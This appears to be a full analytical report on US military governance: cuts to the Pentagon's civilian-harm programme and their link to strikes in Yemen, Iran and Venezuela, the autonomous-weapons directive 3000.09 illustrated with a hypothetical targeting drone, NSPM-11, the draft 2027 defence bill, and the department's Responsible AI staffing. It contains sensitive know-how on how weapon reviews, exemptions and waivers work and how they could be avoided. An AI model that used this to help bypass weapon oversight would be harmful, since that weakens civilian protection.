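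Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose among three options: keep the programme running with 65 percent fewer staff, keep a small central office, or abolish it. Nine chose the 65 percent cut, the mildest option. The other two, who were responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations, rejected all three and asked to keep the full programme. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* calls this a unanimous rebuff, which is slightly too strong because nine commanders chose one of the cuts he offered.

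By April 2026 Hegseth had still not announced a decision, but the programme had already shrunk without one. The steering committee stopped meeting after December 2024, and the Army stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors. One command had shed most of its specialists by March 2025. An official at another told the inspector general that the command did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law behind the centre, and in June it proposed removing most of the posts in its budget request. The Army then moved the centre into its policy offices, a change that one official called "strategic sidelining" in *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025).

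Bowman reported more than 150 specialists before the cuts and ProPublica a little under 200. Both reported about two dozen afterwards, some of them part-time. Central Command had asked to keep all 16 of its specialists and said it could not function with fewer than nine, but it was left with one. Officials estimated that the whole effort cost about $80 million a year before the cuts, including $7 million for the centre.

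The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine in December (seven civilians and two members of the military), according to its report for that year, cited in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The law requires the department to publish this report, which was dated 4 April 2026, but it was still not online in mid-July.

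The few people left have tried to replace lost colleagues by building a prototype AI assistant that gathers information about civilians near an operation. In an Army exercise, it cut the time needed for an assessment by 97 percent, though this figure measures only speed. Such an assistant also needs good records of past harm, and the department has stopped building the database meant to hold them.

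### Yemen, Iran and Venezuela

The department's annual casualty report, which is also required by law, confirmed that its first large campaign under Hegseth, the air strikes on Yemen in spring 2025, killed 153 civilians and wounded 243. Airwars, a British group that tracks such deaths, counted at least 224 killed in 52 days, nearly as many as in the previous 23 years of American attacks there. The campaign took place while the cuts were under way and the programme was in disarray, so it does not show what would happen if the programme were dismantled.

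The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is a fuller test. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress that his forces had used 13,629 munitions and that he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties. He also said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. Bowman's sources said scores of incidents deserved at least an initial review, though many of those involved Israeli strikes. The single investigation does not prove that the other reports were false, since by Cooper's own account Central Command could not check them.

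That investigation appears to be the one into Minab, where a missile hit an elementary school on the first day of the war. ProPublica reported that more than 100 children died, and Iranian health officials counted over 165 dead. Trump at first blamed Iran. Bellingcat, a group that analyses public images, then authenticated video of an American-made Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. Neither Iran nor Israel is known to have Tomahawks. According to early accounts of the military's inquiry, outdated American intelligence led to the strike. The department had not published its findings by the end of August.

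Democratic senators have asked whether the cuts contributed. Their suspicion is reasonable, because the specialists' work included telling schools from military buildings, and Central Command had warned Hegseth a year earlier of "an increased risk of target misidentification". But nobody has shown that a specialist would have reviewed this target in the rush of the war's first day. A defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have ignored even a fully staffed centre, in which case restoring the posts would not be enough.

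A clearer failure came after the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, when Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command and learned that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon redirected the group to the centre, which had nine employees. The 2018 law requires the department's policy to give the public a way to submit such reports.

Other claims rest on statements from anonymous officials or people with a grievance. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's harm assessments until the department pushed him out, calls what remains a legal fig leaf, and a serving official agreed. Another official said the centre was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the Yemen strikes. The Intercept counts the more than 220 people killed in American attacks on boats as civilians, whereas the administration says they were enemy fighters smuggling drugs. A casualty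 programme can't settle that dispute, because it relies on the military's decision about who is a civilian.

### The case for cutting

The Army's main argument was that the programme duplicated existing work. The armed forces already had lawyers, intelligence analysts and targeting staff, and a separate directive on the law of war. Some work also overlapped within the programme, because the centre was supposed to save commands from needing their own experts, but the commands were hiring them anyway. The Joint Staff disagreed with the Army. A lawyer can say whether a strike would be lawful on the facts presented, but doesn't spend days checking those facts. The Army's argument is also weaker if the other safeguards shrink, and The Intercept (2026) points out that Hegseth has fired the military's top lawyers.

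A better argument is that the plan burdened commanders. It gave work to every combatant command, although most had not carried out strikes recently. GAO found that some officials did not know what the plan was supposed to achieve or how it applied to space and cyber operations. A smaller programme, concentrated in the commands that carry out strikes, would have been easy to defend. Instead, the cuts removed 15 of the 16 programme staff at Central Command, which does carry out strikes.

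Hegseth complains about "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". That could fairly apply to McChrystal's directive, which told soldiers when to hold fire, but the specialists of 2022 set no rules of engagement. Central Command told Hegseth's staff that they "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". Commanders about to fight a war have no obvious reason to praise an office that gets in their way, so their support is the best evidence in its favour. That support is still opinion, and most of it became public through leaked memos.

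The law of war applies with or without the programme. It forbids attacks on civilians and requires feasible precautions. But the Air Force general who reviewed the Kabul strike, which killed ten people, found no violation of that law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The plan paid for red teams to try to prevent that kind of error.

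### What the law saved

By late 2026 no part of the system had been formally abolished, which makes formal survival an especially poor guide here.

| Part | Basis | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Senior civilian official | Statute, 2018 | In post |
| Policy on civilian casualties (Instruction 3000.17) | Required by statute, issued by the under secretary for policy | In force at the inspector general's last account, and under review |
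| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Statute, 2022 | Open, with nine staff in July 2026 |
| Specialists at the commands | The secretary's action plan | Almost all gone |
| Steering committee | The secretary's action plan | No meeting reported since December 2024 |
| Database | The secretary's action plan | Stopped before launch |

The statute protected the centre only slightly. The centre went from 40 people to nine, a loss of a little over three quarters. If those 40 were among the 200 or so in the whole programme, the rest of the programme fell from about 160 people to about 15, a loss of roughly nine tenths. At that rate, the centre would have kept four people. The testing office, whose law is much more detailed, lost about three quarters of its authorised civilian posts.

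The law also gave critics a standard to hold the department to. In his reply to the inspector general, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, argued that the department complies because it has named the senior official and the centre still has full-time staff. The inspector general rejected this argument. The law gives the centre nine functions, and the cancelled database was meant to serve three of them. Just Security, a legal journal, notes doubts about the office's political independence since Trump dismissed the previous inspector general, which makes a finding against the department more striking. But an inspector general can only make recommendations, and both of these were unresolved when he published them in May 2026.

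Congress has not granted the repeal or forced the department to rehire. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* quotes Representative Adam Smith telling the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm."

The commanders have done more than the statute to preserve the programme. In April 2026 Colby proposed to rebuild it with 70 full-time staff, let every regional command have specialists again, and move the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. The same commanders endorsed the proposal, and one defence official told ProPublica that without them the programme would be "dead". This fits the pattern Patashnik describes, in which a reform survives because powerful people have come to support it. But the programme had not had time to gain many such supporters. The plan's career tracks for civilian-harm specialists were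 unfinished when the cuts came, so no officer's promotion depended on the work.

Hegseth had not signed the proposal by the end of August. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that in September the United States did not attend a Brussels meeting of an international group on civilian harm that it had founded with the Netherlands three years earlier. Colby's review of the department's policy, including the instruction, is due to finish by 31 December. Democrats take over the House on 3 January, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Smith as next in line to chair its Armed Services Committee.

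## The US directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires certain officials to approve most new American weapons that pick their own targets. One of those officials is Elbridge Colby, the under secretary who is also reviewing the Pentagon's policy on civilian harm. One deputy secretary of defense issued the directive in 2012, another revised it in 2023, and it has outlasted three changes of president. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version.

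### A rule about approval, often mistaken for a ban

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office during the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

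The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The department may build and use such weapons, but their design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Engineers and troops must test the weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Unless a weapon falls into an exempt category, senior officials must also approve it before formal development and again before troops receive it for operational use.

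The requirement for "appropriate" human judgment is the directive's best known and vaguest. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not steer it or approve each shot. A government paper of August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the kind of war. A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks for an hour over empty desert may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody sees a tank before the drone hits it.

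The Arms Control Association objects that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The vagueness is useful because one rule has to cover both a ship's defensive gun and a drone that searches for targets far behind enemy lines. But it also makes it hard to show that an official has applied the rule wrongly.

### An imaginary drone goes through the process

Suppose the Army wants a small attack drone for wars in which the enemy jams radio links. An operator draws a box on a map and launches the drone, which circles over that area for up to an hour. An AI model on board looks for one type of rocket launcher, and the drone dives into the first one it recognises, without anyone confirming the target.

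The Army first has to decide whether the drone is autonomous or semi-autonomous. If the operator had selected a specific launcher or group of launchers, the drone would count as semi-autonomous, even if it steered itself for the last few miles. But under the 2023 text, a type of target is not a specific group, so a drone that may attack any launcher of a given model is autonomous.

The Army then checks whether the drone is exempt from the senior reviews.

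| Exempt category | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | A homing missile that a crew fires at a tank it has chosen |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by attacking equipment in a sudden or massed attack | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment | A gun on an uncrewed boat that fires at attacking drones |
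| Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | An automatic radio jammer |

The hypothetical drone fits none of the exemptions, because it attacks instead of defending and destroys what it hits. If the Army claimed an exemption anyway, it would be expected to document the decision, and the drone would still need testing and a legal review.

The Army asks for approval before formal development. For the largest programmes, formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B, and for others it begins after engineers have reviewed the preliminary design. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. A working group, which includes lawyers and representatives of the weapons-testing office, advises them.

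The three officials must verify seven points. They check whether the drone will stay within the box and the hour. If it cannot finish its attack within them, it must break off or ask the operator for instructions, and in a jammed area it could only break off. They also consider the risk to people and things that are not targets, such as a civilian lorry that resembles a launcher. The Army must show them a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

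During development, engineers look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that they can reprogram the drone quickly. They must do this whatever purchasing route the Army uses, even if the programme is not on the testing office's oversight list. In that case, though, the Army largely judges its own work.

The drone goes through a second review before soldiers receive it. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place among the reviewers, who now look at results instead of plans. They verify that the tests covered realistic conditions, that operators have adequate training, that lawyers have finished their review, and that someone will monitor the drone for changes that could make it fail. The Army cannot avoid this review by calling the drone a prototype, because the directive counts any operational use as fielding, though not tests, exercises or experiments.

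Two years later, the Army wants the same drone to find and attack supply lorries in towns. The targets and surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved, so the drone must go through both reviews again.

### The waiver for urgent military need

If war breaks out before the second review, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it because of "urgent military need". If the deputy secretary agrees, the drone can be used in the war without that review and without any change to the directive. The directive's one sentence on these waivers does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the officials to hold the missed review later.

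The waiver covers only the two senior reviews. The requirements for realistic testing, legal review and human judgment are in other parts of the directive and remain in force. But a waiver removes the senior officials' check on whether the Army has met those requirements.

There are good reasons to have a waiver. The Marines who waited for MRAPs would have benefited from an official who could skip a step, and a wartime secretary who could not waive the directive's requirements might cancel it. Yet a faulty autonomous weapon will do most of its harm in war, which is also when a waiver is easiest to justify. If a long war led to one waiver after another, the directive could remain formally in force with almost no compliance.

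Officials can also speed up approvals without a waiver. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memorandum sets a target of ten days for legal reviews once lawyers have the information they need. It also forbids a service from repeating another's safety review unless a change to the weapon creates a new risk, and it allows interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Many of these weapons are probably in the exempt defensive categories, which would make legal and safety reviews the main checks on them. Hegseth also told commanders to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon.

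### From 2012 to the revision of 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version on 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that its purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that nobody meant to hit. The directive listed causes of failure ranging from software errors to enemy cyber attacks.

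The department kept the directive throughout Trump's first term. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that officials must reissue, update or cancel each directive every ten years, and that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had determined when the new version came out. The new version took effect on 25 January 2023, two months after the directive's tenth anniversary.

Horowitz called the 2023 version "not a major policy change", and a comparison with the 2012 version mostly supports him. The revision added the working group, clarified which office does what, and tied the use of AI in weapons to the department's ethical principles for AI. The 2012 definition referred to a "human operator" and the new one refers only to an "operator", which the new text defines as a person. The revision did loosen the rule by adding the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Cyber weapons remained outside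 the directive, and an official told reporters he believed they had been excluded since 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

In the Arms Control Association's view, the revision appeared intended to make autonomous weapons easier to develop, because it clarified how to get approval. This broadly fits Horowitz's account. A programme manager who knows what the reviewers will ask can prepare for it, and a company may be more willing to invest in a weapon with a known route to approval.

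The directive may have lasted so long partly because it rarely obstructed anyone. It does not cover early research and field experiments. In 2023 even the most advanced autonomous programmes, such as the Air Force's uncrewed fighters and the Navy's uncrewed ships, were still experimental, according to Breaking Defense. Patashnik warned about rules that impose concentrated losses on a few people, but few programme managers can have lost much because of this one. That will change if the services start buying autonomous drones in large numbers, which the planned Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to make them do.

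### What Congress has a right to know

Congress has passed three laws that require the department to report on the directive. The Congressional Research Service lists them.

| Law | What the department must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251, NDAA for fiscal 2024 | Any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days |
| Section 1066, NDAA for fiscal 2025 | The approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year to the end of 2029 |
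| Section 1061, NDAA for fiscal 2026 | Any waiver under the directive | When the department issues one |

These laws make it hard to weaken the directive secretly, but none of them requires the department to have a directive on autonomous weapons. A deputy secretary could cancel it and explain why to the defence committees. The department would then have no review to waive, and so no waivers to report. The law on civilian harm is stronger in this respect because it requires the department to have a policy on the subject.

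The law may still discourage casual waivers, because a deputy secretary who knows Congress will learn of a waiver has a reason to make sure he can defend it. But without a time limit on waivers, Congress could receive a notice in the first week of a war and hear nothing more about that weapon until the next annual report.

### NSPM-11 and the missing update

Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It has four "pillars". Adoption means getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. Adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source systems to their work. Assurance covers testing, security and control, including contract terms that stop a supplier from switching a system off. Accountability means using AI within the constitution and the law, without censorship or unlawful surveillance.

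The order also replaced a memorandum on the same subject that President Joe Biden had issued less than two years earlier, in October 2024. Trump kept the directive, although Biden's deputy defence secretary had signed the current version. In section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

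The deadline was 3 September. Missing it doesn't prove that anyone is obstructing the president, because the department's timetable allows 160 workdays for a new directive, and only about 125 had passed by early December. If Hegseth's staff have already issued an update without publishing it, section 251 requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days.

Without a new text to compare, the best guide is how the memorandum's policy bears on the main parts of the 2023 version.

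| The 2023 directive | NSPM-11 on the same point |
|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment over force | No mention of human judgment over force, but AI must be "controllable", so that people can monitor and correct it |
| Realistic testing before fielding | Rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification |
| Two senior reviews | No mention of the reviews, but an order to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" |
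| Waiver for urgent military need | No mention |
| No fixed date for the next revision | Review every year |

Testing therefore looks more likely to survive than the senior reviews. Hegseth could justify either removing those reviews as an unnecessary barrier or keeping them as a necessary one. The order to review the directive every year changes less than it seems to, because the department's 2026 procedure already requires a yearly review of every directive.

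Commentators disagree about NSPM-11. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the memorandum as part of a turn towards caution because, unlike earlier Trump orders on AI, it demands rigorous testing. He is right about that difference, but the 2023 directive already required rigorous testing of weapons, so the new element for this directive is the pressure for speed.

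### The arguments for changing it

The directive's definitions need revision. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. One weakness is that the 2023 text treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator controls the choice of target, even when software finds and proposes the targets. An operator might receive 60 suggestions an hour and accept nearly all of them, spending a minute at most on each, and his weapon would still be exempt from senior review. The imaginary Army drone, by contrast, may attack only one launcher in an agreed area but needs two reviews.

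The reviewers' time is another problem. The department has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most are probably not weapons. But if one in ten led to an autonomous weapon that needed approval, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman would have to join about 60 reviews, not counting reviews of modifications. They could reasonably leave minor variants to less senior officials and review the new or dangerous designs themselves.

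Some supporters of autonomy also argue that it could make war less deadly for civilians. In a second 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government claimed that automated target identification could make strikes more accurate and less risky for bystanders. That may be true of a well-tested system, which is a reason to keep testing such systems.

The senators who want stronger rules distrust the people who will rewrite the 2023 directive, but are not particularly attached to its wording. In the weeks around the president's order, several Democrats introduced bills on military AI, which the Arms Control Association links to growing unease about the administration's changes to AI policy. The senators' worry has some basis in the order, which lets the department decide which barriers are unnecessary and does not mention human judgment over the use of force.

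An update to the directive could meet the practical complaints without removing the protection. It could cover weapons whose operators merely accept what the software suggests, and drop repeated reviews for trivial changes. Letting the official who has to deliver a drone also approve it would be more worrying, because a similar arrangement failed with the Nimrod. The current reviewers don't manage individual programmes, and two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman, don't run weapons purchasing.

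### Does anyone hold the reviews?

The directive is public, but there seems to be no public count of reviews, refusals or waivers. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons or already has them. The yearly report to the defence committees under section 1066 should list which ones the department has approved. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

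In October 2026, GAO published an audit of ten AI projects, but it assessed them against the department's principles for responsible AI, not the directive.

Few known reviews could mean that few weapons have needed one. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official said in June that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is literally true, hardly any AI weapons can have needed the second review. The official also said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which goes further than the directive requires, although a press statement is not binding.

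It could also mean that the services avoid the reviews, which they could do without openly breaking the rule. The service that wants a weapon first judges whether it is exempt, and the working group advises on this only when a service or agency asks. A service can also keep a weapon in experiments for years. There is no public evidence that any service has done either to escape a review, but there is also no public record that would show it.

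The Pentagon has meanwhile changed other guidance without telling the public. In April 2026 it approved new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, which envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. Bloomberg reporters obtained the document, but the department has not released it. The doctrine doesn't contradict the directive, which already permits such weapons, and it acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. The doctrine could still have more influence than a revised directive on what commanders ask for.

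### What the 2027 defence bill would put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft NDAA for fiscal 2027 would write the directive's review process into statute, so a deputy secretary could no longer abolish it. The committee approved the bill in June by 18 votes to 9, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the autonomy rules into the draft, although they largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and include large parts of another that Senator Mark Kelly co-sponsored.

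The draft goes well beyond the current directive. According to the Arms Control Association, a weapon would have to allow human supervision, give people a way to intervene or stop it, and keep records of how it selected targets. The department would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would also prohibit using AI to launch nuclear weapons, or to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", the vaguest phrase in the directive. The Office of Senator Coons (2026) published a version of his bill that would make the secretary sort weapons and AI tools by the level of human judgment they need, which might make the phrase more precise.

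Small Wars Journal describes Kelly's amendment as a way to stop the department from removing people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Codifying the directive alone would not do that, because the directive already lets a weapon select and attack a target by itself. The new requirements for supervision and intervention might. If Congress meant that an operator must be able to stop the weapon throughout its flight, the imaginary drone would be illegal as soon as heavy jamming cut its radio link. Under a looser reading, it would be legal if an operator could watch and stop it whenever the radio worked. The Army would want to know which reading Congress intended before it spent much money.

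The law would also need people to apply it. An incident register would help only if somebody studied the reports. The draft relies on the weapons-testing office to make sure these systems work as expected in realistic conditions, but the department wants to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

The House bill is much weaker. It requires the department to update its policies on autonomous weapons and military AI and to consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the decisions to the department. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for such rules, criticises the House in its statement *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons* for failing to strengthen human oversight. If the House version prevails, Congress will have ordered much the same update as the president did in June, without specifying what it must contain.

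The two committees were still negotiating a final text in late November. If it omits the Senate's provisions, their supporters will have a better chance next year, when Democrats control Congress. Reed, who co-wrote the bill the provisions are based on, is next in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig. But Trump could veto a defence bill he disliked, and the Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

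## The Pentagon's responsible AI principles and the staff who apply them

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, but the Department of Defense also uses AI to sort intelligence, write software and plan operations. In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI in general, and in 2021 it added six "tenets" for putting them into practice. It calls this approach Responsible AI. The tenets are still department policy, but they rest on a memorandum, and in February 2026 seven of the ten posts in the division that promotes them were empty.

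### Five principles and six tenets

Mark Esper, then defence secretary, adopted the principles in February 2020. They require the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These words mean little until someone applies them to a specific project, such as a team's software for predicting when a helicopter's gearbox will fail.

"Responsible" means that people remain answerable for what they do with the software, so an officer who clears a helicopter to fly can't blame the prediction. "Equitable" means that the team tries to reduce unintended bias, which can affect predictions about machines as well as decisions about people. For example, software trained on helicopters in Arizona could be badly wrong about those that fly over salt water. "Traceable" means that the people who rely on the software can find out which data and methods went into it. To make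 it "reliable", the team must define its purpose and test it for that purpose throughout its life. To make it "governable", the team must ensure that people can notice when it malfunctions and switch it off, in which case the mechanics would go back to replacing gearboxes on a fixed schedule.

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary, set out the tenets in May 2021.

| Tenet | What it asks for | What the helicopter team would notice |
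|---|---|---|
| Governance | Oversight and clear accountability, in each service and across the department | Someone outside the team can question the project |
| Warfighter trust | Training, testing, real-time monitoring and feedback from users | Mechanics learn when predictions are weak, and somebody counts the errors after release |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Tools and guidance for managing risk from design to retirement | Risk reviews as the work proceeds |
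| Requirements validation | Responsible AI in the formal requirements | The order for the software states, say, how many failures it may miss |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Cooperation with companies, universities and allies | Very little |
| AI workforce | People with the right skills and training | Somebody to ask |

Much of this work is department-wide. In 2022 the department published the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan that divided the tenets into 64 tasks. According to GAO's audit *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the Pathway assigned many of these tasks to the services and agencies, which had to find the staff and resources themselves.

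The tenet on requirements now covers less than Hicks intended. She meant it to include the requirements that a council of senior officers approved for all the services, but Hegseth has ended that joint process.

### Why a memorandum binds less

In an NPR report republished by KJZZ, Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO audit, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, "not a department instruction". In principle, officials must obey a deputy secretary's memorandum just as they must obey an instruction. But an office drafting an instruction has to spell out who must do what before the document can get through consultation and legal review, whereas the 2021 memorandum needed only a signature and mostly set priorities.

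Unlike Directive 3000.09, the tenets therefore included no stage at which an official had to stop a project that didn't follow them. The helicopter team could neglect all six without breaking a specific rule. It wouldn't need a waiver either, so nobody could count how often teams ignored the tenets.

A memorandum seems to bind people about as firmly as the current leadership wants it to. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 is also a memorandum, and officials have good reason to take it seriously because Hegseth, who signed it, still runs the department. Hicks, by contrast, left in January 2025.

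The five principles are better protected for AI in autonomous weapons than for other AI, because the 2023 directive applies them there. That makes them part of a standing Department of Defense policy, at least until Hegseth's staff finish revising it.

### Three reorganisations

When Esper and Hicks issued their memoranda, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, founded in 2018, led the department's work on AI and coordinated Responsible AI. Starting in May 2021, a working council brought together people from the services and agencies to solve shared problems.

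In 2022 the department closed the centre and created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose head reported directly to the deputy secretary. Responsible AI gained from the change, at least on paper, getting the Pathway and its own division. In 2023 a further memorandum authorised ten posts, including one for an ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of the audit. Hicks then put the CDAO's powers into a standing directive, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), which took effect on 18 November 2024.

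At about the same time, the working council stopped meeting. CDAO officials told GAO that they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Both were arguably safety work, so the lapse looks more like the result of a staff shortage than of hostility to AI safety. The lapse also began before Hegseth took office, although it continued through his first six months.

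Officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems that collaboration would have eased. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the Pathway. The Air Force, which was building its own oversight system, struggled to learn what others were doing.

The council resumed in August 2025, the same month the department moved the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The move put the office one level further from the deputy secretary and gave the responsible AI staff a superior who believes the department has used too little AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). Even before the move, the Responsible AI Division had never had the independence from delivery that SUBSAFE's engineers have. CDAO officials told GAO that the division's job was to speed up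 adoption by building trust, through testing and monitoring, while streamlining regulatory barriers.

On 18 November 2026, two years to the day after Hicks's directive took effect, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. The announcement, republished by the military equipment site Soldier Systems (2026), attributes the change to President Trump's wish to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the government. The office has a new logo and website, and a mission of getting AI tools to troops "at speed and scale". Existing programmes are to continue without interruption. The announcement does not mention Responsible AI, but this proves little because a press release about a rebranding would not usually discuss safety staff.

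### GAO's ten projects

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department: the five armed services under it, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included software that recognises targets and "agentic" AI, which can carry out a series of steps by itself. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher.

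| Subject | Answers from ten projects |
|---|---|
| Steps to apply the governance tenet | All ten had taken at least one |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Requirements | Four said theirs were not aligned with the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after fielding | Seven expected it and three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some and four had not |

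A team that looks for risks will usually find some, so the six projects with known risks are not necessarily the worrying ones. The four that had found none may have been at an early stage or may not have looked very hard. An early stage could also explain why three officials did not know about monitoring.

The answers on requirements are harder to excuse, because requirements are set first. If the helicopter team's requirements don't mention monitoring, the contractor has little reason to build it in and will probably charge extra to add it later. News reports differ on how bad the answers were. NPR reports that the requirements of four projects were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) makes the stronger claim that none of the requirements in those four projects matched.

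Some obstacles would hold back even a willing team. In Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps respondent said the tools for applying Responsible AI were not available on classified networks. The Air Force respondent complained that companies would not reveal enough about the data and algorithms behind their models. Without that information, a team can hardly make its software traceable.

Ten projects are too few to represent all 378. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. It did not, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency counts as much in the results as the Army. The answers also came from the officials responsible for the projects, who may have described them too favourably.

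No earlier survey had the same questions, so the results don't show whether the department was doing better or worse than in 2021. They also don't measure the effect of Hegseth's AI strategy, because officials answered between June and August 2025, months before he signed it. They could serve as a baseline if GAO repeats the survey.

The staffing figures don't depend on the sample. In February 2026, three of the division's ten posts were filled, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. There were 378 reported projects, or 126 for each member of staff. The Pathway leaves inspecting projects to the services, but three people would struggle even to answer everyone's questions. The division may have lost staff, or it may never have filled all ten posts.

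By April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway came out, the department had finished 35 of the plan's 64 tasks. One of the earliest tasks was to appoint or hire people to lead Responsible AI in each service and agency, which probably did more to get the tenets applied than most documents could.

GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council, setting out its duties and meeting schedule, and address the division's staff shortage. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* mentions that different parts of the department interpret the guidance differently, a problem the council could settle. The department accepted both recommendations in an email, but had carried out neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR. The charter should be easy to write, but the staff shortage is harder to fix, and the department has a poor record on staffing.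 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, and GAO now wants Congress to consider ordering it to finish identifying them.

### Hegseth's case for speed

Hegseth issued the AI strategy on 9 January 2026 as one of three coordinated memoranda, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, sets new deadlines, and requires the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line. Three days later, in a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth said that the danger of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system does what people want.

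He has a point. All software has faults, so a department that waited for perfect AI would never use any, and a rival that accepted some errors could gain an advantage. He also complained that staffing and committee decisions took months or years.

But the harm an "imperfect" program can do depends on its use. One that drafts clumsy letters does little damage, while one that mistakes a school for a barracks could kill a hundred children. Whether speed is worth the risk therefore depends on which program Hegseth means. Sorting the dangerous systems from the harmless ones requires staff and some of the committee work he dislikes.

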